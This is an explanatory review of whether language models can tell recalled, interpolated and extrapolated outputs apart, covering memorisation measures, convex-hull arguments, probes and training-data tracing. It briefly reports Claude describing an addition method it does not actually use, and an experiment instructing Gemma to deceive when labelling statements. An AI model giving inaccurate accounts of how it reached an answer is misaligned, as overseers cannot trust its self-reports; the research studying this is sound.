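# Whether language models know when they are recalling, interpolating or extrapolating, and what this means for factuality

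## Where a model's statements come from, and why origin is not truth

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats. This is how it answers questions, writes code and holds conversations. It learned to do this from an enormous body of writing, and the *origin* of an output is how that training led the model to produce it. Some outputs reproduce something the model stored (recall). Others combine patterns that appear many times in the writing (interpolation), and a few go beyond anything the writing contained (extrapolation).

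Recalled, interpolated and extrapolated statements usually come out in the same confident prose, so a reader cannot tell them apart. This would matter less if the model kept track of the difference and acted on it, but how far models do this has to be tested by experiment. A statement's origin also does not determine whether it is true. A language model, like a person, can recite a falsehood from memory or work out something true that it was never taught.

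### How a model learns and produces text

Developers first split the training text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed calculation that uses them to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training runs the model on real text and, at each position, compares its probabilities for the next token with the token the writer used. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this on the next stretch of text.

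The penalty does not depend on whether the sentence is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training text inevitably contains "errors and half-truths". A model lowers its penalty just as much by predicting these as by predicting true statements. The penalty also doesn't require the model to record its sources, and what the model retains from its training text is stored in its weights without a record of which document it came from. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge*, in contrast to information in a document that the user supplies with the question.

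A language model uses the same steps to produce a stored fact, a worked sum or an invented date. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes these steps. At each token position the model maintains a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which each layer of the network reads and updates. At the first layer the list encodes little more than which token is there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program uses them to draw a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

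Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent facts because they are fitted to the distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. They don't blame word-by-word writing, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

After this first stage, the model is called a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that human or automatic judges prefer. This changes the weights, and therefore the probabilities, but the model still produces tokens from hidden states in the same way. Even "I don't know" is a string of tokens that training has made likely or unlikely in a given context.

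Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, looked at what models do without the second stage. They trained a small model only on Classical Chinese and gave it 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 2.4 times as high for the invented events, even though none of the real ones appeared word for word more than once in the training text. The weights therefore held some information that distinguished real events from invented ones. Yet the model used phrases such as "not known" less often for questions outside the training material (3.5 per cent) than for questions inside it (8.3 per cent). Chen and colleagues trace this to a courtly habit in the old texts, where ministers profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer. The percentages come from snapshots of a single training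 run, so the reversal is only suggestive. There is firmer evidence for the broader result that none of the eight base models they tested across three languages learned to express uncertainty where it was due.

### Three prompts

Three questions make the different origins concrete: the capital of France, the sum of two long numbers, and the birthday of an obscure person.

A language model has stored the answer to a question like what the capital of France is. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowing that Paris is the capital, which a model can apply however the question is worded, from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Formal definitions of memorisation differ on where to draw that line. To study how such knowledge forms, Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. The models first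 learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. They then stopped improving for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, and only afterwards began to link particular facts to particular names.

A model that answers 48,207,193,664 + 7,915,380,427 with 56,122,574,091, without a calculator, has almost certainly worked out the sum rather than recalled it. There are some 8 × 10²⁰ ways to pair an eleven-digit number with a ten-digit one, far too many for any training text to list. Models differ in how they add. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports one algorithm, which works out a carry at each digit, across 29 small models trained on arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model. For 36 + 59, it uses two parallel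 paths, one that estimates the rough size of the result and another that determines the last digit.

For the obscure birthday, a model may have nothing to retrieve or calculate. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A plausible false statement presented as if the model knew it is a *hallucination*. Declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", is *abstention*. Hallucinations "have become less common", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, but they can arise in ordinary training. In the biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues saw confident wrong answers about unseen people appear at the same stage of training as correct answers about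 familiar ones. The models were less confident about the unseen people, which is a first hint that they carry some trace of the difference.

### Origin against truth

Each origin can yield true statements and false ones.

| Origin | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "Paris is the capital of France." | "People use only ten per cent of their brains", a popular misconception that the training text repeats |
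| Interpolated | The correct sum of two numbers that never occurred together in training, though many sums of that length did | A typical-looking but wrong birthday for an obscure person |
| Extrapolated | A correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before | A sum far longer than any in training, with a carry lost halfway |

A common misconception is dangerous because the more often people repeat it, the better a model learns it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has made such errors rarer, but a model that has learned to output the standard correction is still relying on recall.

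In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit additions, 5 per cent of which had random wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By about step 4,000, the models gave the right sums even for these additions, which they had only seen with wrong answers. After step 5,000, they began switching to the false answers, and eventually reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding new pairs correctly. Further training therefore replaced true answers that the models had worked out with false ones that they recalled.

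The new proof, by contrast, appears in no document, but a referee or a proof-checking program can verify each step regardless of how the proof was produced.

Which row a sum belongs in depends on what counts as lying "among" the training examples. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes models that learned three-digit addition and could handle longer sums once the training included a tiny set of them. Most of the longer sums were new to the models, although the training had included others of the same length.

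Where a statement comes from is still evidence of whether it is true, and the strength of that evidence depends on the subject. Addition follows a rule, so a model can use learned patterns to correctly add numbers that nobody has written down together. Birthdays follow no such rule, so a model that has not stored someone's birthday can only produce a typical date, which will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

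### Three grades of knowing an origin

Saying that a model "knows" where its answer came from can mean three things. Information about the answer's origin may be *readable*, meaning that an observer can extract it from the model's hidden states. It may be *used*, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on it. It may also be *reportable*, meaning that the model describes it accurately when asked.

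Researchers usually look for readable information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether an answer will be right. A probe's accuracy can be misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but differences in task layout explained all of it. A probe may also pick up features of the question that anyone could see, such as its subject area. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates this public information from private information, such as whether the model's own retrieval succeeded. Only private information would count as self-knowledge.

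Researchers score a probe, or any other detector, by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure *calibration*, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent probability are right. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers. But a model can be calibrated and know little. One that gives equal probability to all 365 dates is perfectly calibrated about birthdays, even though it has learned none of them.

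A model's hidden states can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, after making half the conclusions invalid with a single edit. The model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output scores for YES and NO also ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but every case fell on the YES side of the decision threshold. Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The experiment tested the validity of arguments, not the origin of answers, but a model could fail to use a signal of origin in the same way.

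To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to label statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split the hidden state into component features. Deleting features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. Much of the information the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

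When Claude does arithmetic, it uses a method that it doesn't report. The two parallel paths produce the 95, but when asked how it got there, Claude describes adding the digits and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations but had to learn to do them without any such guide. A later Anthropic study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), separated use from report experimentally. The researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced an internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

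A model's report of where its answer came from can also be accurate without depending on how that answer arose. Asked how it got "Paris", a model could answer "from memory" and be right because that is nearly always the case. A better report would depend on the origin of the particular answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found roughly this dependence in a narrow setting in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. The models answered "Paris" both when the document stated that Paris is the capital of France and when it was about Ottawa, but they reported the document as the source in the first case and their own knowledge in the second.

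Afendulev and colleagues then copied the internal numbers that a model had computed over the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the text unchanged. The report always changed to match the run that the numbers came from. Swapping the document after the model had answered did not change the report. It is less clear whether the reports were accurate, because the researchers kept only runs that began with the expected report. The copied numbers may also reflect the availability of a supporting document, and the model could still have recalled "Paris" from memory.

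## What it means for text to be memorised, interpolated or extrapolated

Researchers need an independent test of recall to check a model's report that it recalled an answer. Several tests exist, but they give different results for cases as simple as counting to 100. Definitions of interpolation and extrapolation differ even more, and under the best-known one, almost nothing a modern network does counts as interpolation.

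Much of the work on memorisation comes from disputes over privacy and copyright, where the worry is that a model will output somebody's phone number or several pages of a novel. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, distinguish memorisation, where a trained model's weights encode a piece of training text, from extraction, where that text is reproduced in an output. They add that "memorise" is a technical term in this field and doesn't imply anything like a student preparing for an exam.

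### Continuing a training text word for word

The standard definition of memorisation is *extractable memorisation*. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token string p comes directly before s in the training data, and the model produces s when given p and taking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789" in this way, the number is extractable.

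This test is easy to run, but a model can pass it without having stored the passage. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages. Some of these had near-duplicates that the exact-match filter had missed, some remained in shorter fragments, and others were patterns, such as number sequences, that a model can continue without having trained on them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent, so most of the completions came from leftover copies and fragments.

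*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorised text into three groups. Models recite passages that occur many times in training, reconstruct predictable templates from their general pattern, and recollect a few passages seen only rarely. Reconstructed templates and recollected passages are both extractable, but the templates depend much more on general patterns.

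The standard test for memorisation lacks a baseline. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) supplies one by running the test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. When the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. A long exact match is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

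The comparison can also be used to test a single passage. Cooper and colleagues compute the probability the model gives to the passage's ending, then rank it among the probabilities for N unseen passages. If r of the unseen passages score at least as high, the chance of a false alarm is (1 + r)/(N + 1), and they call the passage memorised only if this is below a limit fixed in advance. This rule avoids treating copying after a "repeat after me" prompt as memorisation, because a capable model repeats unseen text just as faithfully, so no passage stands out.

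A model can also memorise text that nobody will ever get it to output. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as a baseline. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older novel were more probable than anything comparable in the newer one, but only 12.3 per cent of the novel was in passages that the model would be nearly certain to reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts. Some passages whose probabilities indicated memorisation would take several times the age of the universe to generate once. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for text that is more probable than the baseline and would appear within a realistic number of attempts. They found almost no evidence that the model had memorised *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data, so a model doesn't necessarily memorise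 the text it is trained on.

### Taking an example out of the training data

*Counterfactual memorisation* asks what a model would have done without the example. For a training example x,

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, applied this to machine translation. They trained 40 models, each on a random half of their sentence pairs, so that some models had seen any given pair and others had not. They measured performance as the average probability that the models gave to each token of the translation in the dataset. For an English instruction about leaving rows and columns empty, with a nearly word-for-word Dutch translation, the scores were 0.85 with the pair in training and 0.55 without it, a difference of 0.30. Another English sentence mentioned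 "our little adventure up in Alaska", but its Dutch translation left the adventure out. Its scores were 0.80 and 0.22, a difference of 0.58. The second difference is larger because general knowledge of Dutch helps a model predict the literal translation but not the omission.

Because the scores vary smoothly, Dankers and colleagues place sentences on a continuum between memorisation and generalisation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the test stricter, because a model may get better at predicting an example it has never seen as it learns from other text. *Contextual memorisation* therefore begins only when a model's loss on an example falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without that example reaches.

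The main drawback is that researchers may have to train hundreds or thousands of models. The measure also misses widely repeated facts. A great many web pages say that Paris is the capital of France, so removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Each page's counterfactual score is close to zero, although the model has plainly stored the fact. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the measure for language models in order to exclude "common" memorisation, such as general knowledge. To find out whether "Paris" was recalled, researchers would have to remove every statement of the fact from the training data.

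### Counting bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation as an amount of information. A text with probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well makes it shorter to write down. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns in the data. A text's *unintended memorisation* is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

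mem(x) = log₂ max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x).

Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵. The trained model then holds 25 bits of information specific to that sentence. This difference should be near zero for the value of 2¹⁰⁰, written out in full, if the reference model can do the arithmetic.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training models built like GPT-2 on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Random strings contain no patterns, so anything a model learns about them is memorisation. As the number of strings grew, the total memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per *parameter* (weight). Storing one string therefore takes about 200 parameters. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised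 the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits were not used to store the strings.

These models had at most 20 million parameters. If the same rate held for a model with 8 billion, its capacity would be about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times that capacity. Such a model can't store most of the detail in its training text, and facts that appear only once seem likely to be lost.

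On real text, the models first memorised and then, once their capacity was full, relied increasingly on patterns shared between texts. With enough training data and no duplicates, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that all the remaining successful completions came from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that failing to detect memorisation with one procedure doesn't show what another would find, and that web text, unlike this data, is full of repetition. The two groups agree that producing a string doesn't by itself prove that a model stored it.

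The number of bits also depends on the reference model. In the experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data. If the reference model has memorised a famous speech, the measure counts the speech as a general pattern, even if the smaller model has memorised it too.

### Private addresses and stock phrases

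Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a test that needs no second model. Take a training passage that consists of a prefix p and a suffix s. The model has memorised it, in the *prior-aware* sense, if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

Here P(s | p) is the probability the model gives to s after p. P(s) is the average probability it gives to s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 of these prefixes at a time. The first condition requires the suffix to be likely after its own prefix, and the second requires it to be much more likely there than after the random prefixes.

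Suppose that a model, given "The murder was committed by", continues with the stock name "John Doe" with probability 0.30, and that the name's average probability after other prefixes is 0.10. The ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3. Now suppose that the model, given a private person's name followed by "lives at", produces the right address with probability 0.30, and that the address's average probability after other prefixes is 0.0001. The ratio is 0.30/0.0001 = 3,000. With m = 0.01 and n = 100, both suffixes meet the first condition, but only the address meets the second.

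Tiwari and colleagues set n separately for each model, using text known to be easy to predict. The ratio was 3.0 for "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" and 4,052 for an obscure string about a "South Atlantic Sea Zone". In the largest models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. The ratio also correlated fairly well with counterfactual memorisation, at 0.71, though only across 50 passages in a small model.

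The test filters out endings that are common everywhere, but it does not separate endings the model stored from those it computed from the prefix. For example, "51, 52, 53" is almost certain after "48, 49, 50" and very unlikely after a random piece of text, so its ratio is enormous. The answer to a sum in the training data also has an enormous ratio, even if the model works it out every time. The figure of 55 to 90 per cent is therefore best read as the share of stock phrases, and some of the remaining passages may not be memorised either.

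### Remembering a sentence and knowing a fact

All four definitions apply to strings, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. Zucchet and colleagues built their biographies to test a model's knowledge of a fact separately from its memory of the wording. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute could appear in several wordings. The researchers kept some of each person's wordings out of training and tested the model on those. A model that fills in the right birthplace in a sentence it has never seen for that person cannot be repeating a stored sentence, and it cannot have worked out the answer by reasoning, because no attribute follows from the others.

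They also calculated how well a model could do if it knew only how common each birthplace or employer was. Any improvement on that baseline must come from information about particular people. For the day and month of a birthday, if all dates are equally common, the baseline loss is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that knows the date has almost no loss. Knowing a person's birthday therefore takes about 8.5 bits, whichever sentence expresses it, and storing a particular sentence takes further bits for its wording.

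A model can know a fact without having memorised text that states it, or the reverse. It may give a person's birthday however the question is worded, but be unable to reproduce a single biography. It may also complete a sentence from a biography correctly, but fail when asked for the same date in different words. Zucchet and colleagues note that training text has to vary enough in its wording for a model to learn the fact and not just the sentences.

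Recalling a birthday and reproducing an exact sentence are both memorisation in the broad sense, since general patterns determine neither. A publisher cares about the wording, but someone who wants a true answer cares about the fact, and a word-for-word test will miss most of the facts the model has learned.

### Between the known points, or beyond them

Interpolation and extrapolation are older than machine learning. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) traces their use for predicting a series to work by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener around 1940. Wiener worked on predicting a projectile's path from its earlier positions, and saw that a message could be treated the same way. In that sense, every word a language model adds is an extrapolation, because it lies beyond the end of the text so far. Current disputes are instead about whether a new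 case lies within the range of the training data.

The usual way to make "within the range" exact is the *convex hull*. Represent each training example as a point, that is, as a list of d numbers. A new point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N, where no weight aᵢ is negative and the weights sum to 1.

If each example is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. If each example is a pair of numbers, plotted as a point, the hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points. Making a prediction for a point inside the hull is interpolation, and making one for a point outside the hull is extrapolation.

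Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this picture carries over badly to many dimensions. A point is outside the hull if there is any direction in which it is more extreme than every training point, and each added dimension creates more such directions. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull as d grows unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. They conclude that in any realistic dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

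The same was true of real images. A trained network represents each picture with 512 internal numbers. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection. They found that 90 per cent of new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures when they used ten of these numbers, but only 1 per cent did when they used 30.

The popular claim that neural networks "only interpolate" is false under the convex-hull definition, because nearly every new input lies outside the hull and networks handle many of these inputs well. If its defenders called every success interpolation, the claim would be empty, since no result could count against it. Saying that models extrapolate also tells us little under this definition, because even a program that copies the answer from the nearest training example extrapolates whenever its input falls outside the hull. Balestriero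 and colleagues therefore argue that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

Their experiments used images. Text adds a difficulty because it consists of separate tokens, and nothing lies halfway between two sentences until someone turns them into numbers. The hidden states of language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the same geometry should apply to them. But the choice of representation determines much of what counts as interpolation.

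### What "among the examples" could mean instead

One reply is that the hull ignores the shape of the data. If training points are spaced around a circle, their hull is a polygon with corners on the circle, so any new point on the circle falls outside it, even one midway between two neighbours. Along the circle, however, the new point still lies between them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes this view to the AI researcher François Chollet. Natural data often lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and on this view a network learns to flatten the surface and interpolate along it. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the surface but are extrapolation with respect to the hull.

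Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, looked for such a flattened surface and found none. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, every test picture lay outside the training hull, even in a late layer with only 64 dimensions. This is evidence against the network having laid its data out flat. The data could still lie on a curved surface, because the points on the circle would also lie outside the training hull.

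Yousefzadeh also measured how far outside the hull the pictures were. The farthest test picture lay about 3,500 units from the hull, which was more than 13,600 units across, so classifying it was moderate extrapolation. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this from leaving the scope of the training data altogether, as when a network trained on animals and vehicles confidently labels a handwritten digit a cat.

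*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures how far a text is from the *support* of the training distribution, meaning all the sequences that the distribution could produce. At distance zero, the model interpolates. For a sequence outside the support, the paper uses how much models of a given type can differ on that sequence while agreeing perfectly on the support. The more they can differ, the less the training distribution determines the answer. This is a sensible way to describe the danger in extrapolation, but nobody can list the support of a web-sized body of text, and a finite sample leaves much of it unseen.

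Distance from the training data can be used to classify a model's outputs as well as its inputs. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) measured how far each picture from an image generator was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. The distances formed two clusters, one of near-copies and one of new pictures. Some of the new pictures were spurious, meaning that the model kept producing almost the same picture although the training set contained nothing like it. As the training set grew, the share of memorised pictures fell and the share of new, varied ones rose. Spurious pictures were most common at intermediate training set sizes.

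With language, we can also test without geometry whether an output combines familiar parts in a new way. For example, a model's training data may say that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, but never that Adam's mentor has a crush on Helen. If the model produces that last statement, the statement is new, though the two facts and the way of joining them are familiar.

Whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating can depend on how the examples are described. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to output the same number it received, using only even numbers. It succeeded on nearby even numbers and failed on odd ones. By size, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network failed to interpolate. But in binary, every even number ends in 0, so the network had never seen a number ending in 1, as 7 does. By that description,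 it failed to extrapolate.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five outputs. We assume that the counting sequence and the translation appear in the training data, that the new sum and the invented birthday do not, and that the original version of the altered quotation appears there many times.

| Output | Extractable | Counterfactual | Bits beyond the reference | Prior-aware | Position relative to the training data |
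|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to 100 | Yes | About 0 | About 0 | Yes | A copy, and also a familiar pattern |
| A famous line with one word changed | Only if the test allows small edits | About 0 for one copy of the original, high for all copies | Depends on whether the reference knows the line | The original passes, but the altered line is not in the data | Very close to one text |
| A new sum | No | No example to remove | About 0 if the reference can add | Does not apply | Depends on the measure: length, digits or exact pair |
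| A translation | Yes, if the model repeats it exactly | Anything from low to high | Anything from low to high | Usually yes | Familiar words and rules, perhaps in a stored combination |
| An invented birthday | No | No example to remove | About 0 | Does not apply | A typical sentence with a typical date |

Counting to 100 shows why a baseline is necessary. The extractable and prior-aware tests both label the sequence memorised, but a capable model would continue a baseline sequence such as 74,301 to 74,400 just as well, even though it is unlikely to be written out anywhere.

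Whether the altered quotation counts as memorised depends on how many changes the test allows. A word-for-word test treats a line with one changed word as new text, which is clearly wrong if the model stored the line and garbled it. Cooper and colleagues therefore also count near-copies, allowing up to five token edits in a 50-token ending. This raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that was extractable within 100,000 attempts from 12.3 to 18.7 per cent. A near-copy is still false if the user asked for the exact words, even though it came from memory.

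Liu and colleagues' distinction between completion and extraction is enough to classify the new sum. A model can complete the sum correctly, but nobody can extract it from the training data, because it was never there. A translation is harder to classify, because the model may have needed the stored example for one phrase and only its general knowledge of the language for the rest.

The literature is most confusing about cases like the invented birthday. Cao argues that hallucination is extrapolation, since a made-up reference goes beyond anything in the training data. The claim about the birthday does go beyond the data, but its wording is ordinary. It combines a familiar kind of name, a stock phrase and a date that occurs in many documents, so a measure based on patterns in text would count it as interpolation. Interpolation is the more useful description because it explains why the sentence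 looks normal. The model has filled a familiar template with a typical value, but it lacks the 8.5 bits of information needed to pick out this particular person's birthday.

### Answers that draw on both recall and computation

The definitions so far assume that one could, in principle, tell which process produced an answer. Du and colleagues tested whether the processes are separate. They used small models that had memorised false answers to some additions but still added correctly elsewhere. Such a model might look up the false answer without adding the numbers, or it might always add the numbers and then, for the memorised additions, replace the result with the false answer.

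To find out, the researchers decoded only the first digit of the sum from each layer, as if that layer were the last. In the third of four layers, this gave the correct digit for about half of the falsely labelled sums and the memorised false digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the false digit appeared nearly every time and the correct one almost never. The models had therefore computed at least part of the true sum before giving the wrong answer.

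A second task showed that recall depended on this computation. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again after training on data that included some false answers. A model must identify the mentor to work out the answer from the facts, but it could in principle recite a memorised answer without doing so. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the hidden states, the models became worse at producing the memorised answers too, although the damage was smaller than for answers that the models worked out. Memorisation reused the computation for reasoning, with small adjustments for the exceptions.

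A model can therefore combine recall and general computation in producing a single answer, at least in networks of four and eight layers trained on artificial tasks. The answer 7143 for 3012 + 2473 was clearly memorised, since no calculation would give it, but the process that produced it could not be classed cleanly as recall or computation. Large models have much more varied training, and there is no reason to expect them to separate the two more sharply.

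### Working definitions

For questions about factuality, a definition of recall should cover facts as well as sentences, and should exclude answers that the model computes rather than stores. The counterfactual and bit-based measures come closest to meeting these requirements, provided they are applied to everything in the training data that states the fact, however it is worded.

A model *memorises* when it stores information about particular training examples beyond what the general patterns in the data would give. An output is *recalled* to the extent that it depends on this information, so that the model would have been much less likely to produce it without those examples. Naming Paris as the capital of France is recall in this sense, and so is repeating a stored birthday or a popular misconception.

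*Interpolation* means producing an output that lies among the training examples on a stated measure, such as the length of a sum or the patterns that a sentence combines, and *extrapolation* means producing one outside their range on that measure. Neither term is much use without a named measure. The convex hull of the training examples is a poor choice because nearly every new output falls outside it and would count as extrapolation.

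The three cases form a continuum. Freeborn treats pure memorisation as a limiting case, like a look-up table that has to grow with every new example, whereas a rule stays the same size however many examples it covers. Most systems fall between the two, with a rule, some exceptions and some half-learned regularities. A model may have both memorised the answer to 7 + 5 and learned a method for addition, but it has to rely on the method to add 48,207,193,664 and 7,915,380,427. Whether that larger sum falls inside or outside the training data depends on whether we compare the number of digits, the pattern of carries or the exact pair of numbers.

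## Tracing an output back to the training data

Someone who has a model's training data can investigate where one of its statements came from without asking the model. They can search the data for the statement, estimate how the model would differ without certain documents, or train a model on documents written for the purpose.

### Searching for matching text

A program can search trillions of words quickly if it first builds a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, ordered alphabetically by the words that start there. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the part it has to search. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes suffix arrays covering 5 trillion tokens. Counting how often a phrase occurs in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

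Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used such an index to trace whole answers from the OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest model, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. An answer of 450 tokens keeps at most 23.
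3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score, by how well they fit the question and answer.

The first three steps, which need the most computing, take about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was "built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found training documents with the same words, and a reader could open them to judge their reliability. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output or as evidence that the output is true. The model might have learned the fact from other pages, and a popular falsehood would also match. OLMo also solved a competition math problem, and one line of its solution, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, occurs word for word in the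 post-training data. The match doesn't show whether the model remembered that line or calculated it.

A missing match is weak evidence that a statement is new, because the training data may contain the same statement in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. For fragments longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on how high it ranked the true source. Renaming a variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share.

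The source may also be in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that deletes facts from a model's Persian training text to test whether the model can still state them in Persian after learning them in English. A search for the Persian sentence would miss the English source of such an answer.

### Estimating what a document changed

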